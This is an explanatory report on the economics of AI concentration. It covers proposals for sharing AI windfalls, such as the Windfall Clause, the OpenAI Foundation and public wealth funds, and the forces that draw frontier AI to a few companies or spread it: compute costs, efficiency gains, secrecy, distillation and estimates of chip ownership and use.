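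If all the leading developers signed the clause, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, and the race might even slow a little because coming first would be worth less. But no AI company is publicly known to have signed. OpenAI almost certainly knew of the idea, since it helped to fund the research and O'Keefe had an OpenAI email address when the paper came out. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that a company should be less willing to sign the more likely it is to earn a windfall. The clause may therefore attract mainly companies that will never have to pay.

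A tax would bind every company in a country, including those that wouldn't volunteer. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that a tax would be more legitimate and probably easier to collect, and they were happy for a good global tax to replace the clause. They argued for the clause partly because persuading a few companies seemed easier than winning a political majority, and because a company that already had its windfall could afford to lobby against a new tax. No company is known to have signed in the six years since, so persuading companies now looks harder than it did.

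### $167 billion in assets and $41 million in grants

The largest existing arrangement for sharing the proceeds of AI is the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. EconoTimes reported that it held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. Inside Philanthropy noted that even its original stake of $130 billion was far larger than the Gates Foundation's assets. The OpenAI Foundation's grants for 2025 came to about $41 million, or about 0.025% of its year-end holdings.

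Part of the explanation is that the charity received its stake on 28 October, nine weeks before the end of the year, and had hardly any experience of giving money away on this scale. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 lists grants of $7.6 million. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director in March 2026.

The Foundation's wealth is also mostly in unlisted OpenAI shares, which it can't use to pay a hospital. But OpenAI's employees have sold billions of dollars' worth of shares to private investors, so the Foundation could probably have sold some too.

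American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, and Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) pointed out that the 5 percent rule therefore doesn't apply. Five percent of the Foundation's $140.2 billion would be $7 billion, some 170 times what it gave.

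If OpenAI's shares rise quickly, a share sold in ten years could pay for much more research than one sold now. But a charity that keeps nearly all its assets in one company is taking a very large risk. OpenAI had to lower its target valuation this autumn because AI stocks fell, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg. If the Foundation still owns about 22 percent, its stake would be worth $33 billion less at the new target than at the old one. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the Foundation to spread its investments in case the AI boom ends badly.

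The Foundation is the company's controlling shareholder, so a large sale of its shares could alarm the other investors. Its directors may find such a sale difficult because most of them also sit on the company's board.

### What the Foundation has pledged since

The Foundation has announced much larger sums than it has paid out.

| Announced | Amount | Purpose | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Curing diseases and "AI resilience" | None given |
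| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Medical research, jobs, AI resilience and community groups | Over the next year |
| May 2026 | $250 million to begin with | Preparing for AI's economic effects | First projects expected later in 2026 |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 American non-profits | Already selected |

These amounts overlap. In March, Taylor explained in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the $1 billion included early money towards the $25 billion. The smaller programmes probably count towards it as well. A billion dollars would be about 24 times the grants of 2025, but at a billion a year the $25 billion would take 25 years to give out.

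AI resilience means preparing society for the dangers of AI, for example by detecting disease outbreaks early and paying for independent tests of AI models. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, heads the programme, so a tester who depends on its grants might hesitate to publish something damaging about OpenAI.

Some critics care less about the amount than about who is giving it. Catherine Bracy, who runs the non-profit TechEquity, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. Others compared the Foundation with California's non-profit health insurers, which became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The insurers' charitable wealth went to new foundations with their own boards, which had no reason to protect the insurers.

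Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that it was equally important to ask whether OpenAI's product was serving humanity. A free chatbot that gives good medical advice to millions of people might do more good than the grants. But judging the charity by the product makes its success very hard to measure, because almost anything the company sells could count as charitable work.

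### The founders' own money

Anthropic has no charity with a stake like this, but its founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That pledge was worth at least $112 billion when the company went public, the same order of magnitude as the OpenAI Foundation's holdings.

The founders could be better donors than a committee, and they can start without waiting for a law or a court. But donors control the wealth they pledge until they give it away. The founders can decide when to give and which causes to fund, and the value of their pledges will rise and fall with Anthropic's shares. If AI made them rich enough to shape a whole country's schools or hospitals, that would also be a form of concentrated power, even if they gave generously.

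### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund would leave these choices to a government. The government puts shares or tax revenue into a fund, invests the money for its citizens, and spends the returns on public services or pays them out. Norway has built a fund of well over $1 trillion from its oil. Alaska pays most of its residents a yearly dividend from a similar fund.

OpenAI's June 2026 public policy agenda includes public wealth funds, tax changes and benefits that workers can take from job to job. It doesn't commit OpenAI to put any of its own shares into a fund. The OpenAI Foundation had given more detail in May, when Siddarth and Zaremba announced the $250 million programme in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. They want to test funds like those of Norway and Alaska, and taxes on unusually large returns. Tax rates or dividends could rise automatically if wages fell as a share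 of national income or a few companies took most of the gains.

This would avoid having to predict whether AI will become an ordinary industry. If it did, the extra taxes would never start. Otherwise, the law would be in place before the winners had the money to fight it, though a legislature could still repeal it.

A fund holding shares in today's AI companies would pay each person little. If the American government owned 10 percent of OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, and 10 percent of Anthropic, valued at $1.1 trillion, the two stakes would be worth $235 billion, or about $690 per American. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get about $28. The dividend would replace much of anybody's wages only if these companies became many times larger, which is also when the public would most need it.

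The American government has shown it is willing to own part of a technology company. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for subsidies that Intel had been awarded but hadn't yet received. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

A similar stake in an AI developer would bring in money without giving the public much influence over the technology. If the stake carried real voting power, the government would be regulating a company whose profits it shared, and a president who wanted to use the company's AI against opponents would have another way to pressure its managers. Placing the stake in an independent fund whose directors the president couldn't dismiss would reduce this danger.

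### Who gets paid in other countries

OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity, but its largest community grants have gone to American organizations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports 208 recipients in the first round, all in the United States. The 163 groups in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) are in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The foundation's medical research should benefit people in more countries, because a treatment for Alzheimer's disease developed in Boston can also help patients in Nairobi who can afford it.

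National taxes and wealth funds may not benefit people in other countries. The country where an AI company is based can tax it and spend the money on its own voters, while a country that only buys the company's services may lose jobs and get nothing back. O'Keefe and colleagues also feared that automation would stop poor countries from becoming richer by making goods cheaply with low-paid labour, as many have done.

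They considered international sharing one of the clause's main advantages over tax. Yelizarova, in *Windfall Trust*, describes a body that could receive the money. Its assets would belong to everyone in the world, and it would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the global minimum income. The $170.8 billion from the company earning $2 trillion would give the poorest billion people about $171 each per year, which would matter far more to them than the $21 from an equal worldwide split would to the average person.

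The company's home government might not let that much money leave the country. It could tax the profits first, and voters who had lost their jobs to AI would probably demand this. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that an independent international body decide when a tax should replace the clause. They thought a well-designed global tax should replace it, but not a badly designed national one. A powerful government seems unlikely to accept that body's judgement about its own taxes.

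### Money without a vote

All these arrangements can leave control of AI with the same few companies. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded this about their own proposal, and said that if a company paid in shares, those shares should carry no votes. People could receive a good income from an AI company and still have no influence over what it built, whom it served or whether it kept paying them.

Their paper contains a good example, although it uses the case as a precedent for corporate generosity. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no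 part in the decision.

Defenders of income sharing can reply that money gives people power of their own. Someone who doesn't need a wage can afford to go on strike, hire a lawyer or start a newspaper, and a group can pool its money to buy computing power. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are a small example. The Foundation gave $450,000, with no special restrictions on campaigning, to PICO California, a network of community groups that belongs to the coalition criticising the Foundation. PICO California intends to stay in the coalition. But during the Musk lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed the internal communications of several non-profits that had criticised it, and some of them took this as intimidation.

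The money gives people more independence if it is hard to take away. Someone who lives on a monthly payment from the company that produced the wealth has more reason to hesitate before opposing it than someone who owns shares outright or has savings in several places. Even a democratic government can cut a dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote against him, whereas citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive generous benefits from oil but have far less power to choose who controls it.

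The reply also weakens as AI becomes more capable, since a strike does nothing if AI can do the strikers' work, and a lawsuit only helps if the company obeys the court.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose collective bargaining as a source of influence that AI might not remove. AI companies train their models on information that other people produce, such as news, research and records of how customers use a product. One journalist has almost no bargaining power, because information is easy to copy and a company can do without any single article. Vincent and colleagues want producers to form organisations that negotiate for all of them at once, as trade unions do. These organisations could demand payment, limit what a company does with the information and require it to report on its use.

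*Democratising AI* (2023) gives a moral reason for such payments: generative AI draws its value partly from centuries of human effort. On this view, people would have earned the payments and could bargain over them instead of hoping for a gift. Unlike the recipients of a windfall fund, they would also have something to withhold.

Producers who bargain together might break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear when they may do so. AI companies have already copied much of what people have written, and no union can take it back. The producers' power therefore depends on companies continuing to need new information from people. That seems likely for news and records of how customers behave, but less likely for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers and AI can generate its own exercises.

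## What draws frontier AI to a few companies, and what spreads it

Open models, rival laboratories and organised producers all restrain an AI company better when its customers can switch suppliers. The number of suppliers depends mainly on how much a frontier model costs to build and how quickly others can copy it.

### A large bill before the first customer

A developer has to pay for chips, researchers and failed experiments before it can sell anything. These costs are the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Answering one more question takes only a little chip time and electricity, so the average cost of an answer falls as use grows.

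In a hypothetical example, two companies have equally good models, and each spends $10 billion a year on development. Running the model costs $1 per million tokens, and both charge $3.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, in millions of tokens | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Development cost per million tokens | $1 | $10 |
| Average cost per million tokens | $2 | $11 |
| Yearly result | $10 billion profit | $8 billion loss |

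The small company would have to sell five times as much to break even. If *D* is total demand, *p* the price, *c* the running cost and *F* the development cost, the market has room for about *D*(*p* − *c*)/*F* companies of equal size, which is two in the example. If demand tripled while development costs doubled, there would be room for three. Rising development costs therefore reduce the number of companies only when they rise faster than the total that customers pay above running costs.

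Competition also pushes down the price. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra wrote the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, they found, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and the top two models on a popular ranking were so close that users would prefer OpenAI's answer to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. Prices barely covered running costs. Economists call the extreme case Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. At that price, which is $1 in the example, even the large company loses $10 billion a year.

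Korinek and Vipra still thought economies of scale might concentrate the market later. Companies with high fixed costs can't sell at running cost forever, so some leave the market unless somebody keeps covering their losses.

Their best evidence that newcomers could get in was Musk's xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that xAI later agreed to rent its entire first large data centre, and part of its second, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. xAI was still expanding the second one, so it hadn't given up. Still, a company with enough money can apparently get near the frontier more easily than it can attract customers.

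### Revenue buys the next model

Marciniak describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. Anthropic went through this loop quickly in 2026. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute would rise from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next.

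OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. Its annualised revenue only reached about $50 billion at the end of November, so the year's revenue almost certainly didn't cover all of that spending. Investors covered the difference because they expected much larger revenue later. The loop therefore depends partly on investors' confidence and could stall if they lost it.

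Google and Meta depend less on outside funding, since advertising revenue can pay for their chips. A company that already runs a search engine or sells office software can also offer its model to existing users and learn from how they use it.

The loop doesn't always favour whoever is ahead. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet its revenue was catching up as demand for AI that writes software grew rapidly. The loop is much harder on everybody outside the leading group. OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculated that if two companies that together had a fifth of the world's AI compute kept growing at the faster rate, they would have about four fifths of it within five years. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the leaders would reach the limits of the chip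 industry first. But the rent for AI chips has already risen by about 30 percent this year, for universities as well as companies, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic are buying so much compute.

### Experiments that only work at scale

Sutskever argued in 2017 that most progress came from running big experiments quickly. Some improvements also barely show up in small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers to illustrate this with mixture of experts, the design that lets Kimi K3 use only some of its parameters at each step. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25, which is 100,000 times larger. A small laboratory that tried it would see a 10 percent gain and might reasonably move on.

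Researchers therefore have a professional reason, besides the pay, to join a company with a lot of chips. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Zuckerberg offered recruits "industry-leading levels of compute" and enormous pay packages. Meta was still trying to catch up in May 2026, so chips and salaries don't produce a leading model straight away.

Universities can't make such offers. They can study small models and efficient methods, but Marciniak points out that they may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about frontier systems. The public then has to rely on experts who work for the companies, or who use compute the companies gave them.

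### AI that works on its successor

METR found that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. This suggests another loop, in which each model speeds up work on the next. The estimate is rough: Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and has taken part in more than 90 percent.

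Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. To go 1.9 times as fast with the same chips, Anthropic would need AI to multiply its research labour by about 3.2. If it had also doubled its research chips, multiplying labour by about 1.8 would be enough. By Tadepalli's estimate, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 percent to less than half once the extra compute is counted.

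Anthropic's rivals can buy chips but not the models that Anthropic hasn't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published on 4 December, gives an idea of how far those models are ahead of the ones on sale. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Its best model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though under less favourable test conditions.

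Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model whose lead over the company's product is larger than that product's lead over OpenAI's. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that is stronger than Astra. It is therefore clearer that the two companies are ahead of everybody else than that either is ahead of the other.

How much an internal model helps a company depends on whether it can invent new methods or mainly carries out people's ideas. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded in its study that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. For now, such models seem to help mostly by letting people test their ideas faster, so a rival with better ideas could still overtake the leader. That will become less likely if models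 learn to come up with the ideas themselves.

Amodei has proposed that developers wait after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. He wants the time for safety tests, but a pause would also slow the loop that favours the leader, as long as its competitors couldn't use the time to speed up their own.

### The same ability for a sixth of the compute

Matching last year's frontier model gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put many tests on a single scale and compared models' scores with the compute used to train them. In that comparison, the training compute needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year. AI chips have also become about 30 percent more cost-effective a year. Together, these gains cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of about 7.8 each year, so a training run that costs $1 billion today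 would cost about $130 million in a year and $16 million in two. For developers who rent chips, this year's rise in rents has roughly cancelled the hardware saving.

Other estimates are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter replied that this result depends mainly on models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so other models easily look efficient by comparison. Still, followers can sometimes copy an inefficient leader, and in those cases the higher estimate applies.

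Falling costs let followers reach a fixed level of ability, but that doesn't mean they catch up, because the frontier keeps moving. If the pace METR has recently measured continues, by the time today's billion-dollar model costs $16 million, the leaders' models will handle tasks about a hundred times as long as they do now.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a record of how well the company's models had learned to predict text since 2023, which is data that laboratories rarely share (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also wrote that progress in algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

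If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to do the same work in less than two days.

On LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this really bad news for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might not need such a cluster. Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" Claude models allows for the largest and strongest to have used more computing. He is right, so the claim is weaker evidence about the best models than it first appears. But California and New York law use 10^26 operations to decide which models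 count as frontier models, and Anthropic now wants that lowered to 10^25.

### When the recipe is secret

By Kaplan's figures, many more organisations could now build a frontier model if they knew how. The $200 million pays for a training run by a developer that already has the right methods, and finding those methods takes far more compute than using them. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.

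Suppose two laboratories have the same number of chips, and one of them makes all the discoveries that raise efficiency sixfold a year. If its methods leak to the other after *t* years, it always has the equivalent of 6^*t* times as many chips. That is about 1.6 times as many if the methods leak after three months, 6 times after a year, and 36 times after two years. Whether better algorithms spread AI or concentrate it therefore depends on how quickly they reach other laboratories.

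Research ideas now spread more slowly than they did when Google published the transformer. Anthropic let METR examine sensitive data about its research but removed the explanation of what was driving its acceleration. McCandlish wrote that publishing the explanation would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His worry about safety may well be justified, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell which motive is at work because the evidence is in the part that Anthropic removed.

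Publication wouldn't help everyone equally either. If a method's benefit grows with the size of the training run, as in Davidson's example, the companies with the most chips gain most from it.

AI companies find it hard to keep secrets because the people who know them change jobs. Anthropic's founders, for example, brought with them what they had learned at OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists other routes, including blog posts, spies and San Francisco house parties. Suppliers also sell specialised training data and practice tasks to the leading laboratories at a premium, then offer them more widely and cheaply some months later. American laboratories, in turn, use efficient methods developed in China.

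### Learning from a rival's model

A follower can also copy what a model does without knowing how it was built. In distillation, the follower sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. For programming tasks, it can run the code and keep only the answers that work. The follower pays to use the model after the leader has already paid to find out how to solve the problems.

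The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, ChinaTalk reports. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead to about six and a half months, close to the seven that Epoch AI has measured.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of compute adds only about three months and a week to the lead. By the same arithmetic, distillation has helped the Chinese laboratories about as much as having four times as many chips. The Institute had little evidence, mainly experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, so these figures could easily be off by some months. ChinaTalk estimates that the real gap is about two months longer, because American companies wait longer to release their best models.

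To stop rivals from learning from their models, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. In September, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of harvesting answers in a campaign of 151 million exchanges. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that the new measures have cut the data such customers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find workarounds. Programming is especially hard to protect because customers need to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can learn from those steps without seeing the reasoning behind them.

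Distillation only works on models that people can use. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies delayed each new model's release by another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh material to learn from. Delaying a release for safety tests would therefore shrink the leaders' lead less than one might expect. But a company that stopped selling its best AI in order to use it against everyone else would also cut off one of the main ways rivals catch up.

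### If AI shares collapse

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, and investors began to talk seriously about a bubble. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, warns that a crash could increase concentration. He thinks a bust like those of the railways could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

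Some historical evidence supports Wheeler. After the American panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's railway track went bankrupt, and J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined many of them into a few large systems. The example of the two AI companies shows why such consolidation happens. The small company loses $8 billion a year and survives only while investors cover its losses. If they stop and the large company takes over its customers, the large company's average cost falls from $2 to about $1.91, making it slightly harder for the next challenger to compete.

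The most advanced AI companies may not be the best able to survive a crash. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted serious doubts about whether Anthropic will earn enough to service its debts, and predicted a junk rating for its bonds, which would indicate a substantial risk that lenders won't be repaid. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. A small laboratory with few debts might outlast either of them. The large cloud companies have profits from other businesses, although Epoch AI reports that their spending on data centres now uses up most of those profits.

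A crash would also make it cheaper to enter the industry. Chip rents and researchers' pay would fall, and bankrupt companies would sell their equipment. Marciniak points out that the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s left behind infrastructure that was still valuable after share prices collapsed. AI chips lose their value quickly, because at 30 percent improvement a year, a dollar buys about 3.7 times as much computing after five years. A company that bought its rivals' chips would therefore gain only a brief advantage, though the rivals' sites and electricity connections would stay useful for longer. If the leaders could no longer afford to quadruple their compute every year, followers would have more time to learn their methods.

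Whether a crash spreads AI or concentrates it probably depends most on who is allowed to buy the failed laboratories. Selling their chips to many buyers would help newcomers. If Google bought Anthropic or OpenAI whole, including its staff, secret methods and unreleased models, the crash would bring about much of what OpenAI's founders feared in 2015.

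## How concentrated advanced AI is in 2026

How concentrated AI looks depends on what one counts. Google owns the most AI chips, Nvidia designs the most, OpenAI probably uses the most of any developer, and Anthropic sells the strongest model. If Google bought Anthropic, Google's share of the world's AI chips would hardly change, because Anthropic rents nearly all the chips it uses, but its share of the strongest models and of the revenue from them would jump.

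### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, mostly in TPUs, which it designs itself.

Epoch AI measures stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

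No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, Epoch AI describes roughly these steps:

1. Use Nvidia's revenue and the average price of its AI chips to estimate how many it sold.
2. Divide the chips among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's part. Microsoft's was about 21 percent in 2024.
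3. Compare the result with what the buyers spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's part had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's spending during an AI expansion. Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 percent.
4. Allow for discounts. The largest buyers probably pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip, which gets them 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average price would suggest.

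Epoch AI then repeats the calculation many times with slightly different inputs and reports the median. It assigns Google and Amazon the chips they each designed.

The results are uncertain by several percentage points. Google's TPUs could amount to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate, the five companies' share rose from about 60 percent to two thirds. Both versions show a similar increase, so the trend is more certain than the level. Measuring in H100-equivalents also ignores differences in memory and software that can make one chip much more useful than another for a particular job.

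### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarize such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration equal to the sum of all firms' squared percentage shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 2,000.

The table applies this to a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The figures for the five largest owners are rounded from Epoch AI's estimates, most of which appear in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). CoreWeave rents out AI chips.

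| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.4 | 22% | Unknown |

The named owners contribute about 1,250 points. The remaining 22 percent belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and others whose individual shares nobody has published. These owners add almost nothing if all of them are tiny, and about 90 points if they are roughly five companies, each as large as CoreWeave, which is probably the sixth-largest owner. The index therefore lies between about 1,250 and 1,350, roughly what seven or eight equal owners would produce.

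The 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 (Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated these guidelines as current in October. Older guidelines called anything from 1,000 to 1,800 moderately concentrated, and ownership of AI chips would fall in that range.

The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. If Google bought Microsoft, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 17 = 850 points, to more than 2,100. If Google bought CoreWeave, the largest independent chip-renting company, the index would rise by about 215 points but stay below 1,600. The authorities also presume harm if the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market, but Google and CoreWeave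 together would have just over 29 percent. The authorities could still object to that merger on other grounds.

This comparison is rough, because the guidelines are meant for markets where customers choose between products. Meta doesn't run a cloud business, so it doesn't offer its chips to anyone else.

Chip design is far more concentrated than chip ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65 percent of the total, and that Google's TPUs made up nearly 20 percent. These two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,600. Most of the leading designs also depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. OpenAI's founders worried about who would have the best researchers and the most computers, but they hardly mentioned the suppliers, where the industry is now most concentrated.

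### Who uses the chips

The companies that own chips are not necessarily the ones that use them for frontier AI. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave separate estimates of the compute that five American developers used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
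| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmest, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated how many chips this could run. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the price of renting chips, and got 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had.

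In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were already running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11 percent of them. If they take six months, only 12 million were running and OpenAI used nearly 15 percent. The same calculation gives the five developers a combined share of 38 to 51 percent.

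Google and Meta use many chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see, and Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind therefore gets perhaps a third of Google's compute. Google has far more chips than any other company, but DeepMind may have less compute than OpenAI.

The HHI for use depends almost entirely on which users are included. If the market consists only of these five developers, the index is about 2,220, well into the highly concentrated range, though any market of five firms would be in that range because even equal shares give 2,000. If the market includes everyone who runs AI chips, the five contribute only about 325 points to the index. The narrower market is more relevant to the founders' fear, because a company that uses its chips to recommend videos isn't competing to build AGI. But the narrower figure leaves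 out the Chinese laboratories, which Epoch AI hasn't yet covered.

Developers that rent chips also depend on the chips' owners. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and has since added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Several of these suppliers compete with the developers that rent from them. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reported that the division formerly known as xAI had second-quarter revenue of $2.56 billion, up 247 percent from a year earlier. SpaceX credited most of the growth to deals such as those renting its data centres to Anthropic and Google.

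A cloud company is unlikely to suddenly cut off a laboratory that rents its computers, because it would have to break a contract worth billions of dollars. It could more easily favour its own laboratory when new chips arrive. OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves by renting from several companies, but most of the large providers are among the same five hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers would spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, which makes it hard for other companies to become an alternative.

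### How many developers are near the frontier

Far more companies can build a strong model than can own a million chips. One common ranking comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It rates models much as chess federations rate players. If one model has *D* more points than another, it should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

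Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, lists Anthropic first in March 2026 with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek came next, with 1,449 and 1,424. By the formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent.

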